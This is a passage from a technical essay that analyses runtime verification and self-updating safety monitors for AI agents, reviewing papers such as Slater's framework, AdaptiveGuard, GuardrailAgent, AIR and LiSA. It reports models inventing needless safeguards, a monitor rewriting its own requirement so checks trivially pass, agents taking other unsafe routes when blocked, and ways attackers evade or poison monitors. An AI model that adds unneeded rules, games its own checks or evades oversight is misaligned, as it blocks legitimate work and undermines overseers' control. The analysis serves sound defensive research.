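Nobody can check R1 to R3 conclusively before launch, because whether they hold depends on how well the sensors are working at the time. The controller that makes the decisions, a MAPE loop, is easier to check. The team modelled its four stages as automata with clocks. UPPAAL, a model checker, explored the combined states these automata can reach and confirmed nine general properties, including that the controller never gets stuck, that every analysis ends, and that the controller carries out every plan it makes. UPPAAL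 also confirmed R4, since stopping after two seconds does not depend on the sensors. Each property took less than 12 minutes to check.

Such a proof is worth little if programmers make mistakes when they turn the model into code. ENTRUST avoids this step by running the automata directly on a small virtual machine. The virtual machine itself has been tested rather than proved correct, but other systems can reuse both the machine and its tests.

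For R1 to R3, the engineers prepare a model with gaps. Each sensor is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability or rate for each move between them. The engineers decide on the states in advance: the sensor is on or off, and each measurement is accurate or inaccurate. The current measurement rates are missing until the vehicle supplies them. The assurance argument has matching gaps:

| Claim | Evidence | When it is available |
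|---|---|---|
| The controller works as designed | UPPAAL results | Before release |
| The virtual machine works | Test results | Before release |
| R4: the vehicle stops if it finds no configuration in time | UPPAAL result | Before release |
| R1 to R3: measurements, energy and cost | Calculations for the current configuration | After each reconfiguration |

### Checking configurations at sea

When a sensor's rate changes, the controller enters the new rate in the model and uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to check all 147 of the vehicle's configurations (seven combinations of active sensors at 21 possible speeds). PRISM calculates how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be on average, whereas UPPAAL established whether an event can happen.

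In simplified form, the expected number of accurate measurements over 10 metres at speed *v* is

(10/*v*) × Σ *xᵢ rᵢ pᵢ*(*v*),

where *xᵢ* is 1 if sensor *i* is on and 0 if it is off, *rᵢ* is its measurement rate, and *pᵢ*(*v*) is the probability that a measurement at that speed is accurate.

In one test, the vehicle travelled at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 each taking four measurements per second. It took about 29 measurements in the 3.6 seconds it needed to cover 10 metres, and enough of them were accurate. Then sensor 3 slowed to one measurement per second. The total per 10 metres fell to about 18, which is too few even if all are accurate, and Calinescu and colleagues calculated that only 13 would be. The controller discarded every configuration that broke R1 or R2 and chose the remaining one with the lowest value on its cost function, which used sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2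 metres per second. It switched sensor 1 on, then sensor 3 off, then adjusted the speed.

The controller then filled the gaps in the assurance argument with PRISM's results and stored the completed version. An auditor can later read the argument for any configuration the vehicle has used. Where people supervise the system, an operator can read the argument before approving a major change.

The evidence for R1 is weaker than R1's wording suggests. PRISM checks only that the vehicle takes at least 20 measurements on average, so a vehicle that passes can still take only 17 on a particular stretch. A monitor's error rate is also an average, so a company would be wrong to read it as a promise about each day's email.

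The second case is a currency-trading system that combines six online services, such as one that reports exchange rates and one that places orders. Each service has two providers, which gives 64 configurations. A run must succeed with a probability of at least 0.9 and take at most five seconds. If the controller finds no suitable configuration in two seconds, the system skips the order so that it never trades on stale data. In one test, the exchange-rate provider's reliability fell from 0.976 to 0.9. The controller replaced it with a provider rated at 0.995, which left enough margin to use a faster but less reliable provider for another service. It found this solution because it checked whole configurations rather than each provider separately.

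In simulations with failing and recovering components, both systems chose the right configuration, as judged by the model, after every change. If the vehicle had kept its initial configuration during the failures, it would have taken between 7 and 15 accurate measurements per 10 metres. In 120 further trials with randomly chosen energy figures and cost weights, the vehicle found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and stopped when none did. ENTRUST's designers also built and tested both systems.

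PRISM checked the vehicle's 147 configurations in under 1.5 seconds and the trading system's 64 in under 2 seconds, which only just meets the trading system's deadline. The checking time grows exponentially with the size of the system. With five providers for each service, the trading system would have 15,625 configurations, and checking them at 30 milliseconds each would take almost eight minutes. The system would then miss its deadline after every change and skip the order. Calinescu and colleagues consider the method suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

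### Estimating instead of calculating

Weyns and Iftikhar (2019), in *ActivFORMS*, keep most of this design but replace the exact calculation with statistical model checking. The software simulates the model many times and counts how often the requirement holds. A standard result, the Hoeffding bound, gives a number of runs that is always sufficient. To estimate a probability to within ±ε with confidence 1 − α, it is enough to run

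N ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

simulations. For an error of at most one percentage point with 90% confidence, this comes to about 15,000 runs. The tool that Weyns and Iftikhar use stops earlier when the results allow it.

The test used 15 battery-powered wireless sensors on a university campus in Leuven. The network had to keep its average packet loss below 10% and use as little energy as possible, and the controller had 216 configurations to choose from. With an error of one percentage point and 90% confidence for packet loss, the approximate method checked all 216 and adapted the network in 37 seconds on average. PRISM checked only about eight configurations within its eight-minute limit. The approximate method therefore made better choices, with 4.9% packet loss against 6.1% and slightly lower energy use. It also used about 27% less energy than the usual practice of running every sensor at full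 power.

The 90% confidence applies to each estimate separately. Out of 216 estimates, around 22 could be off by more than a percentage point. A controller that looks for the best result tends to pick configurations whose estimates are too favourable. This does little harm when the loss limit is 10% and the chosen configuration has a loss of 5%.

An error of one percentage point matters much more for the office monitor, which may let through only one confidential file in a thousand, because the error is ten times the permitted rate. Reducing it to 0.05 percentage points would take about six million runs by the Hoeffding bound, and each run would use a language model instead of a small automaton. Statisticians have more efficient methods for rare events, but ActivFORMS does not include them.

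### A simple controller in reserve

ENTRUST and ActivFORMS check a configuration before using it. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the late 1990s according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), instead lets an unverified controller run. A decision module switches to a second, simpler controller before the first one can cause harm. Engineers verify the simpler controller and the decision module in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes this as a way to certify advanced controllers that could not meet current standards on their own.

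The decision module has to switch to the simple controller while the system's state is still recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a car is approaching a wall, and the simple controller applies emergency braking. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the car needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, or 40 metres at 20 metres per second and 5 metres per second squared. If it is still travelling at that speed 30 metres from the wall, it has not crashed yet, but its state is no longer recoverable. The module must switch slightly before the car is 40 metres from the wall, because the car keeps moving between checks.

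This guarantee does not depend on the unverified controller, so its developers can retrain it as often as they like. But the other two parts must both run correctly in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the reserve controller need not be verified in advance if the system checks its commands at runtime. In one of the paper's case studies, F-16 aircraft provably avoided colliding with each other even though their neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

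*GURU* (2026) applies the design to learned agents. The agents propose actions, and a rules engine either accepts them or falls back on a validated algorithm. Similarly, an office monitor could let its self-written policy decide on ordinary emails, while a fixed decision module would hold all outside mail if that policy was about to break a limit.

However, the decision module must recognise danger without relying on the component it supervises. In a car, it can measure the distance to a wall, but a fixed program can recognise a confidential file only by its label. Simplex can therefore enforce an outer limit for labelled files, within which the policy can change freely. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) also describes the transfer to language models as an open problem, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols rather than hardware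 faults or explicit logic errors.

### Whether a monitor meets the same conditions

The controllers in ENTRUST and ActivFORMS choose from a finite list of configurations. A monitor that chooses between 20 thresholds and three approved classifiers has 60 configurations, fewer than the underwater vehicle has. But if it decides whether files may be sent for each combination of ten folders and four groups of recipients, it has 2⁴⁰ possible policies, about a trillion. Rules written in free text cannot all be listed. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the ways a language-model agent can fail cannot all be listed either. An update gate does not need a list of policies, because it only has to check the one the monitor proposes. Without a list, however, it cannot determine whether a better policy exists, or whether any policy would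 meet the requirements.

Checking a proposal by calculation also requires a model of how the agent and its surroundings behave. Engineers understand a sensor well enough to draw its Markov chain. For a language-model agent, a program can learn the chain from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) does this for a simulated household agent. Experts choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The software counts how often the agent moves from one combination of facts to another, and PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe. Of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues, only *ProbGuard* treats safety as probabilistic.

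A learned chain can omit a fact that affects the agent's behavior. An office agent that has just read an attacker's instructions will behave differently from one that has not, but the model represents them identically if none of the chosen facts records whether the agent has read such instructions. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their statistical guarantee does not cover a poor choice of facts.

Even when the model has the right structure, its numbers are hard to obtain. Wang and Wei calculated that the household tasks would require between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs to keep the error within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. They used 30 per task, which was enough to give useful warnings but not to certify the model. Updating the monitor can also change how the agent behaves, which makes the earlier runs a poor guide to its new behavior.

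The vehicle's sensors report their own measurement rates, but a monitor can't report its own error rate, so someone has to label a sample of cases to find it. When several detectors are combined, their joint error rate also depends on how their errors are related. If two detectors each miss 5% of confidential files, both miss 0.25% of the files when their errors are independent, but 5% when they miss the same files. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the probability of a violation that holds however the errors are related. The calculation still needs an error rate for each detector, and retraining a detector changes that rate.

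The sea currents do not adapt to the vehicle's behavior. Weyns and Iftikhar exclude systems that contain "entities that pursue their own goals" and assume that the surroundings change much more slowly than the system adapts. Attackers violate both conditions. The agent may also violate the first, like the customer-service agents that took other unsafe routes when a safeguard blocked them. An error rate from before an update may therefore be wrong afterwards, because the update changes what the attackers and the agent try next. Some researchers model the surroundings as an opponent in a game and calculate the worst result over all its strategies. This requires a list of the opponent's possible moves, which they can produce for tool calls but not for everything an attacker might write.

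### When an update rewrites the requirement

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the requirements are correct and leave it to other methods to justify them. This is reasonable for the vehicle, which can change its speed and sensors but not R1. If the controller could also change R1, it could respond to sensor 3 slowing down by lowering the requirement from 20 accurate measurements to 10 and keeping its old configuration. PRISM would confirm that 13 measurements are enough, and the controller would fill every gap in the assurance argument with correct evidence.

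The office monitor does something similar when it writes the finance-folder rule. Its written requirement changes from "no labelled file goes to an outsider" to "no finance file goes to an outsider". A check that the monitor follows its new rule will succeed, because the rule is both the policy and the standard for judging it. The check would also succeed if the rule allowed every email. A monitor that writes its own rules breaks this condition more directly than any other that ENTRUST relies on.

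Research on self-adaptive software deals with changing requirements. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between adaptations that preserve a system's function when its surroundings change and those that meet its users' new needs. They also describe two approaches, RELAX and FLAGS, that let a system satisfy a requirement more or less strictly depending on conditions. In both, engineers still decide in advance which requirements are flexible.

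Weyns and Iftikhar added a limit on delays to the requirements of the running network at Leuven. A designer had to write the new goal, build a model that predicts delays, extend the controller's automata and verify them again. An operator then loaded the result, and the rest of the installation was largely automatic. The software waited until the controller was idle, queued incoming signals, copied the old state into the new automata and restarted. The average delay fell from 18.6% of a communication cycle to almost zero, while packet loss rose from 5.78% to 7.10%, still below the limit for packet loss.

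A company can restore the separation by setting a requirement that the monitor's rules must meet, such as fixed limits on leaks and false alarms. The finance-folder rule is then one possible way to meet that requirement, and it can fail the check, for example by blocking too many emails to the auditors.

Someone still has to decide which emails in the test set count as leaks. If the monitor's own judge decides, an update to the judge also changes the requirement. When the requirement really does change, for example because the company decides to share its planned prices with a new partner, a check based on the old labels will reject the correct update. A person with the authority to approve the sharing has to change the labels first.

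### What a monitor can take over

The approach to the platform transfers well because the update gate, the log and the program that applies the rules do not depend on the content of the rules. Engineers can verify these components once and keep them in the fixed core. As in ENTRUST, the monitor should run exactly the file that the gate approved, without translating it. This approach works for rules written in a formal language. If the policy is a prompt, a language model has to interpret it, and no comparable evidence shows that the model will follow it as written.

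A monitor can also keep a fixed argument and supply new evidence for each update. Before release, engineers write down the claims every update must support and the kind of evidence each claim needs. The monitor can supply new test results, but it cannot drop a claim because the results are bad.

The deadline and fallback also apply to the monitor, but the right fallback depends on the reason for the update. If the update is meant to reduce false alarms and the gate hasn't finished checking it by the deadline, the company can keep the old policy. If the update is meant to close a leak, the old policy is known to be unsafe, just as the vehicle's old configuration was known to be inadequate once a sensor had slowed down. Keeping the old policy would let more price lists out, so the monitor should hold the affected emails until someone has checked the update.

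### When refusing is a safe fallback

Refusing is a safe fallback, by the definition of a recoverable state, if refusing every further action from the current state would keep the system safe. For the rule that no confidential file may leave the company, this is true at any time before the email is sent, because a held email has leaked nothing.

Blocking every action is unsafe when harm will follow unless someone acts. In an example from Wang and Wei, a household agent is not allowed to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If the monitor blocks everything the agent tries to do while it is fetching a parcel from the porch, the stove stays on. The safe fallback is to switch the stove off, so the monitor must be able to do that itself or let the agent do it. The same problem arises with a patient's alarm that an update might block, and with a trading system that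 skips an order its customer needs to limit a loss.

Even when refusing to act is safe, it can make an agent less useful. Without a monitor, Wang and Wei's household agent behaved unsafely in 40.63% of cases and completed 59.38% of its tasks. When the strictest setting stopped the agent at any sign of risk, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.60%, but the agent completed only 10.42% of its tasks. When the system instead described the risk to the agent and let it choose again, unsafe behaviour was 14.07% and completion 47.74%. Describing the risk leaves the agent more useful than stopping it does, but cannot be the final safeguard because it relies on the language model to act on the warning.

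The Leuven network has a fallback other than refusing. If the controller finds no valid configuration, every sensor transmits at full power and sends duplicate packets along all available routes, which drains the batteries but keeps the data coming. The nearest equivalent for the office monitor is to send held emails to a person for review, which takes staff time but lets the auditors get their accounts. This works only while there are few enough held emails for people to read. An attacker who can make the gate time out repeatedly could fill the review queue, so the company should limit each hold to the kinds of email that the failed update concerned.

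## Experiments with monitors that accept their own updates

Some experimental monitors have no update gate, so when they write a rule or retrain themselves, the new policy applies to the next request. Their developers report large reductions in successful attacks, but much of the improvement comes from parts of the monitor that never changed, or was measured on attacks very similar to those the monitor had just learned from.

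### How the Self-Improving Safety Framework writes its rules

Slater's monitor, built on the MAPE-K loop, is called the Self-Improving Safety Framework. A filter blocks any incoming request that matches a stored rule. A judge model, GPT-4o, reads each request that passes and the protected model's answer to it, then decides whether the answer is harmful. If it is, GPT-4 Turbo receives the request, the answer and the judge's reasons, and writes a rule to stop similar requests.

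The rule writer chooses between two kinds of rule. A pattern rule blocks requests that contain certain words close together. A similarity rule turns the offending request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and blocks later requests whose numbers are close enough to those.

Before a rule goes live, a program checks only its format. If a draft fails this check, the program still makes an update by storing a similarity rule that blocks near-copies of the offending request. Operators can see every rule on a dashboard and switch it off, but only after it has started affecting users.

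One of the rules blocks any request in which "crack", "bypass", "hack" or "decrypt" comes shortly before "passwords" or "security". The rule passes because its format is correct, although it would block both a thief asking how to crack passwords and a student asking how websites make it harder to crack passwords.

### Why the headline result changed

Slater published two versions of the work, with very different results. Both versions report tests on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, in which the monitor started with no rules and guarded a model without safety training.

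| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| When the judge reads an answer | After the user has received it | Before the user receives it |
| Rules written | 234 | About 240 per trial |
| Attacks blocked by rules | 283 | 278 per trial on average |
| Attacks that succeeded | 45.58% | 0.27% on average over five trials |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0% | 4.38% |

The rules blocked slightly more than half of the attacks in both versions. (The first version's cost section implies 237 blocked attacks instead of 283, which would still be nearly half.) The main change was moving the judge, which could only trigger a new rule after the harm was done in the first version but could also withhold the answer in the second. The fall from 45.58% to 0.27% therefore comes mostly from that move, and is weak evidence about whether the monitor had become better at writing rules.

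The judge's errors may also account for most of the new false positives. It raised 8 false alarms on 200 harmless exchanges, a rate of 4%, close to the system's 4.38%. Other tests of the system gave rates as low as 1.5%.

Slater tested the rules more directly by letting the monitor learn from half of AdvBench, freezing its rules, and running it on the other 260 requests. The learned rules stopped 178 of them (68.5%), the judge caught 81, and one got through. Without the judge, up to 82 attacks would have succeeded. Without the rules, the judge would have faced all 260 and, at the same miss rate, let about three through, which an experiment of this size cannot reliably distinguish from one.

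A further test supports the same conclusion. When only one of the two forms of rule was available, the rules blocked 36 attacks instead of 278, but attack success rose only from 0.27% to 0.38% (two attacks in 520). Slater acknowledges that the judge alone would keep attack success low. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the fixed judge works than that the monitor's own rules do.

The rules save time only on the attacks they block. Checking the rules takes about 15 milliseconds, while the judge takes about a second. Harmless requests, which make up most ordinary traffic, still have to wait for the judge. Slater suggests replacing the judge with a smaller model, or releasing some answers before the judge has read them. Either change would alter the part that produced the 0.27%, and the second would bring back some of the first version's weakness.

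Nor is the judge as fixed as it looks. OpenAI runs GPT-4o and could change or withdraw it without notice, as Slater points out.

### What a perfect score proves

The judge's perfect score on 200 harmful exchanges does not make its miss rate zero. If the true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still gives a perfect score at least 5% of the time is

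*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which statisticians use as the upper limit at 95% confidence. For 200 cases it is about 1.5%. A judge that misses one harmful answer in 70 would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

Suppose the company with the office agent wants to show that its monitor lets through fewer than one confidential file in a thousand. Setting *p* to 0.001 and solving for *n* gives

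*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

The company therefore needs about 3,000 fresh emails with confidential files, and the monitor has to catch every one. If it misses one, the company needs about 4,740 such emails in total to support the same claim. An office that produces ten a month would take 25 years to collect 3,000, so most of them would have to be artificial. Someone would have to show that the artificial emails resemble the real ones.

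Repeating a test on the same cases is a poor substitute for testing new ones. Slater's five trials each used the same 520 requests, for a total of 2,600 attempts. About seven succeeded, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.13% to 0.40% for attack success. This interval covers variation between runs, but not uncertainty about requests outside the set. A single trial with one success in 520 would give an upper limit of about 0.9%.

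Each new rule in Slater's monitor only tightens the policy, so earlier evidence about misses still holds after an update, but earlier evidence about false positives does not. The monitor wrote a rule after roughly every second attack, so a false-positive rate measured at the start of a trial would soon be out of date.

The first version blocked none of the 520 harmless requests in its test, which puts an upper limit of 0.6% on its false-positive rate. The second version blocked 4.38%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The 0.6% limit applied only to the first version and to requests like those in that test.

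### Learning from unusual requests

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use a novelty detector instead of a judge to decide when the monitor should learn. The monitor is a small language model, GPT-2, which the team trained to sort requests into safe and unsafe. For each request *x*, it takes a list of numbers *f*(*x*) from one of the model's inner layers and measures how far it lies from the average of each class:

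*d* = √((*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)).

Here *μ* is the average for the safe or the unsafe class in the training data, and Σ describes how widely the data spread in each direction. A given gap adds less to the distance in directions where the training requests vary more. If a request's distance to the nearer class is greater than that of 99% of the training requests, the monitor treats the request as new and retrains on it using LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

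The team made 1,050 attacks by disguising harmful requests with ten published techniques, such as role-play scripts, Base64 encoding and translation into Zulu. The detector recognised 95.5% of them as new, and 96.8% of the requests it flagged were attacks. The paper's headline score of 96% combines these two figures.

More than half of the requests in that test were attacks, so the second figure is higher than it would be in use. The published rates imply that the detector also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary requests, or 3.5%. If one request in a thousand were an attack, the detector would flag about 95 attacks and 3,500 ordinary requests in every 100,000. The paper describes no step that checks whether a flagged request is harmful before the monitor retrains on it. The experiment didn't need one because the team retrained the monitor only on attacks.

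To measure how fast the monitor learns, the team retrained it on one attack at a time and tested it on 50 others made with the same technique. The monitor reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Llama Guard, retrained in the same way, needed a median of four. Role-play scripts were, unsurprisingly, among the quickest to learn, since attacks that use the same script share most of their text.

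A monitor could learn this quickly to catch every attack translated into Zulu by refusing all requests in Zulu, and the test included no harmless Zulu requests that would have revealed this. The team developed the monitor with Transurban, a toll-road company with a customer-service assistant. After two updates, the assistant might refuse to help a customer who asked about a bill in an unfamiliar language.

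The team checked whether the monitor still worked on the 954 ordinary requests using F1, a score that combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful requests that are flagged). F1 stayed between 85% and 86% and moved by at most 0.4 percentage points during retraining. This is good evidence that the updates did not change how well the monitor handled familiar requests, but weaker evidence that it handled them well, because 640 of the 954 requests were harmful. A monitor that refused everything would have a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 80% if F1 treats harmful requests as the class to find, as is usual. When the team retrained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the monitor caught every attack and also scored 80% on the ordinary requests. It may have been refusing nearly everything, and the team would need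 a separate false-positive rate to tell.

In the main test, the team reset the monitor before each new technique. In a further test, which was closer to real use, the team kept one monitor through all ten techniques in sequence, and it caught every test attack. As the paper describes it, however, each score came from the technique the monitor had just been trained on, so it is hard to tell how well the monitor could still detect the earlier ones. The retraining also used only the 992 attacks that the novelty detector had recognised. Ming points out that harmful content that looks ordinary may never trigger an update.

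### When the teacher makes mistakes

A monitor that learns from a judge inherits the judge's blind spots. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect. Its monitor checks requests against a store of known attacks, then checks the answers to requests that passed. When the answer check catches an attack that the request check missed, the attack becomes a candidate for the store. The monitor also collects attacks and research papers from the web, and no person approves the additions.

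The learning works well against repetitive attacks. Starting from an empty store and learning only from its own answer check, the monitor raised its detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attacks. It did much worse against PAIR and TAP, two methods in which a language model rewrites each attack several times, so the attacks have less in common.

Chang and colleagues then looked only at the attacks that had demonstrably produced a harmful answer. The request check, with a full store, missed 13.7% of these, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those misses. So about five in six of the misses never became updates. The monitor could run for months without learning from them, and its own log would contain few failures.

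Slater's judge is much more accurate, at least on AdvBench, but in the first version it both triggered the learning and supplied the attack-success figure, so any attack it missed counted as a success for the monitor. The judge and the rule writer also come from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they share a developer or a base architecture. Highly accurate models also shared more errors, so choosing two better models would not necessarily make them more independent.

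A rule writer that shares the judge's errors is unlikely to notice that a flagged answer was harmless. In Slater's design it is not even asked to check. Adding a second model to confirm each flag would help, but by less than one might expect. Suppose each model wrongly flags 4% of harmless answers. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.16% of answers. With a correlation *ρ* between the errors, the figure is

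*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between pairs of language-model judges. If GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had that correlation on Slater's task, they would both be wrong on 0.97% of harmless answers, six times as many as if their errors were independent. Their actual correlation could be higher or lower, since neither study of shared errors measured it.

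Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Hossain and colleagues calculated that ten judges with this correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share. To do this for a self-changing monitor, people have to label some cases, including harmless ones that the judge flagged.

### Familiar attacks and short trials

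AdvBench, published in 2023, consists of direct requests for harmful content. The models in Slater's monitor may have been trained on them. The requests also don't change when the monitor blocks them, whereas a real attacker will reword a refused request. Slater did not test disguised requests or attacks spread over a conversation. AdaptiveGuard's tests include disguised requests, but each technique is fixed in advance.

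Chang and colleagues went further and tested two ways an attacker might respond. Adding text meant to confuse the request check did not reliably work. The other method replaced words with synonyms until the request no longer resembled anything in the store. More of these requests got past the comparison with stored attacks, but a second tool that looks for known strategies caught enough of them that overall detection rose slightly. These results are encouraging for the monitor's decisions, but they do not cover attacks on its learning, such as planting false examples on the websites it collects from.

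Slater describes another such attack, in which someone could send requests designed to make the rule writer produce very broad rules, so that the monitor starts refusing legitimate users. In the office, an outsider might try to make every suspicious message mention the quarterly accounts, hoping the monitor would learn to block any email about them. Slater's defences are the format check and the operators' off switch. Slater leaves testing the attack to future work.

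*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the office example. Its system watches for incidents such as an agent copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. When one occurs, the agent tries to undo the damage and then writes a rule to block similar plans. The same model, GPT-5, acts as the agent, recognises the incident and writes the rule. The paper describes no check on the rule before it takes effect.

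The team ran 100 risky programming tasks three times, letting the agent add or revise rules after each incident. Incidents fell from 54 in the first round to 6 in the second and none in the third, with only nine rules. For a simulated household agent, they fell from 67 to 5 and then 2. Because each round repeated the same tasks, these results mainly show that the rules prevent incidents like those that produced them. That is useful to a company that wants to avoid leaking the same price list twice, but three rounds are too few to show whether the rules would pile up, conflict or become outdated over a year.

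The results also don't show how much legitimate work the new rules would block. Xiao, Sun and Chen ran 85 harmless tasks and found that the system mistook none of them for an incident, though by the formula above the true error rate could still be as high as 3.5%. But this test measured how well the system recognised incidents using rules written by people, not how often the agent's own rules blocked harmless plans. None of the 85 tasks involved programming, the area in which the agent had written rules against copying files.

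### Rules for failures that never happened

In these experiments, nearly every update responded to a real attack or incident. But people will sometimes ask a deployed monitor to fix a problem that doesn't exist, for instance when an employee mistakes an ordinary email for a leak. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by giving language models records of a simple board game and asking them to choose safeguards that would remove the failures. In the key condition, every move was legal and marked as such, so the right choice was to add nothing.

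When the records had no striking features, the models added the safeguard against an imaginary rule violation in none of the 60 runs. When some games repeated a square, which the rules allowed, they added it in 15 of the 60 runs. They explained that the repeated moves probably broke a special rule, which they apparently borrowed from other board games. One model produced 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate depends heavily on which model writes the rules.

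The false alarms disappeared when the task instructions were changed, either to remove the assumption that failures had occurred or to state that the list of rules was complete. Slater's rule writer receives a request only after the judge has declared a breach, so its task still includes that assumption.

Wang and colleagues then let the models add safeguards over four rounds, but not remove any. The process accepted a safeguard as long as the number of failures did not rise. Even with neutral instructions, the needless safeguard was present in 1 of 60 runs after the first round and in 11 after the fourth. Slater's monitor also cannot retire a rule automatically, although an operator can switch one off.

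The needless safeguard did no damage in the game because it blocked only a move that never occurred. An invented rule about office email would probably match some real messages, and judging the monitor only by the number of leaks would give no grounds for removing the rule. When Wang and colleagues accepted a safeguard only if it cited a failure that a program could confirm, the needless one was never accepted and the two useful ones always were. Zero acceptances of the needless safeguard in 60 runs is still consistent with a true rate of about 5%. The game also made confirmation easy, because a program could tell for certain whether a move was legal.

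## Experiments with monitors whose updates must pass a check

A confirmed failure shows that a monitor needs a new rule, but not that the rule it wrote will decide later cases correctly. Two monitors from 2026, LiSA and VEPA, therefore count how many labelled cases support a rule before they rely on it. VEPA also uses a program to compare each new rule with the existing ones. EVOLVE, from the same year, writes its rules as small programs and has a language model inspect the code. All three beat the alternatives in their developers' tests, but none of their checks guarantees that an accepted update preserves earlier correct decisions.

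### Counting the cases behind a rule

LiSA's monitor is a language model that answers "allow" or "refuse". LiSA never changes this model. It keeps a memory of rules in ordinary English and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. At the end of each day, a stronger model reads users' reports of wrong decisions and writes up to three broad rules from them. One such rule in *LiSA* lets people in confidential roles share public information, such as event schedules, with outsiders.

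Broad rules fail where similar cases need different answers. In the office, the price list and the accounts are both finance files for outsiders, but the price list must not go to the supplier and the accounts must go to the auditors. When LiSA finds a group of similar reports with both labels, a program writes a pair of local rules, one for each answer. The rules list the details that separate the two kinds of case, such as the type of document or the reason for sharing it.

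A broad rule reaches the prompt only if it has enough evidence. LiSA counts the cases in which the rule's advice matched the correct label (*s*) and those in which it did not (*c*). It treats the rule's accuracy *θ* as unknown and starts from a uniform prior, which makes every accuracy between 0 and 1 equally likely. After the counts, *θ* follows a Beta distribution:

*θ* ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*).

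LiSA takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, the value that *θ* exceeds with a probability of 95%. If no case contradicts the rule, the probability that *θ* lies below *x* is *x*^(*s*+1). Setting this to 0.05 gives the bound

*x* = 0.05^(1/(*s*+1)).

For a rule that has been right every time, one supporting case gives a bound of 0.22, ten give 0.76, and it takes 58 to reach 0.95.

LiSA's default threshold is 0.55. A rule with no contradicting cases needs five supporting cases to pass (four narrowly miss), and a rule with one contradiction needs about seven. Passing shows only that the rule is very probably right more than half the time, so a company that relies on a rule to release finance files would want a much higher threshold.

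The count can also overstate the evidence, because a new rule's first cases come from the whole day's reports, whether or not they concern the rule. Suppose the office monitor wrongly allows six emails in a day, only one of which contains a price list. A new rule against sending price lists then starts with six supporting cases and passes the threshold at once.

LiSA applies no threshold to local rules. These rules exist only where the evidence conflicts, so a threshold would suppress many of them. But one report of each label is enough to create a pair, so a single mistaken report alongside a correct one can give the model a wrong rule the next day. LiSA does show the model how many cases support and contradict each local rule.

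The tests simulated five or ten days of use on three benchmarks. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether sharing some information is appropriate in its context, and AgentHarm contains harmful requests to agents. The monitor decided 50 or 60 cases a day and learned only from its own mistakes. After each day, it decided a separate set of cases that it never learned from. The score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for allowing and refusing.

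With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the monitor, the average score rose from 0.818 without memory to 0.962 with it. Removing the local rules lowered the score to 0.931. Removing the evidence threshold lowered it only to 0.959, so the threshold hardly mattered when the labels were correct. The largest drop, to 0.915, came when Flash-Lite also wrote the rules instead of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The simulation reported every mistake, including harmful cases that the monitor had allowed. Office staff would often miss those cases. The bound applies to the rule, not to the monitor's decisions, because a language model still has to read and apply the rule. *LiSA* therefore offers no guarantee for the whole system.

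### Rules that a program can compare

VEPA's rules are not English sentences but conditions that a program can execute. A language model first turns each action of the agent into a typed event, a record with eight fields: actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorization, context and tool. Every entry in a field comes from a fixed list of values. A rule combines a condition on these values with a decision:

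data.sensitivity = confidential and recipient.affiliation = external → refuse

If an active rule matches the event, its decision is final. If none matches, the rules abstain and a fallback decides.

This format makes two faults precise enough for a program to look for. Two rules *r* and *r′* conflict if they give opposite decisions and some possible event satisfies both conditions. With *d* for a rule's decision and Scope for the set of events that satisfy its condition, this means

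*d*(*r*) ≠ *d*(*r′*) and Scope(*r*) ∩ Scope(*r′*) ≠ ∅.

Each condition lists requirements on individual fields, so a program can check whether the two rules share a permitted value in every field. The check covers every event the format can express, including events that have never occurred. No such check is possible for LiSA's English rules, because their effect depends on how the model interprets them.

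The other fault is a regression. When checking for regressions, VEPA counts an abstention as a wrong decision. A program can look for regressions only among stored events with known labels, so the quality of the archive limits this check.

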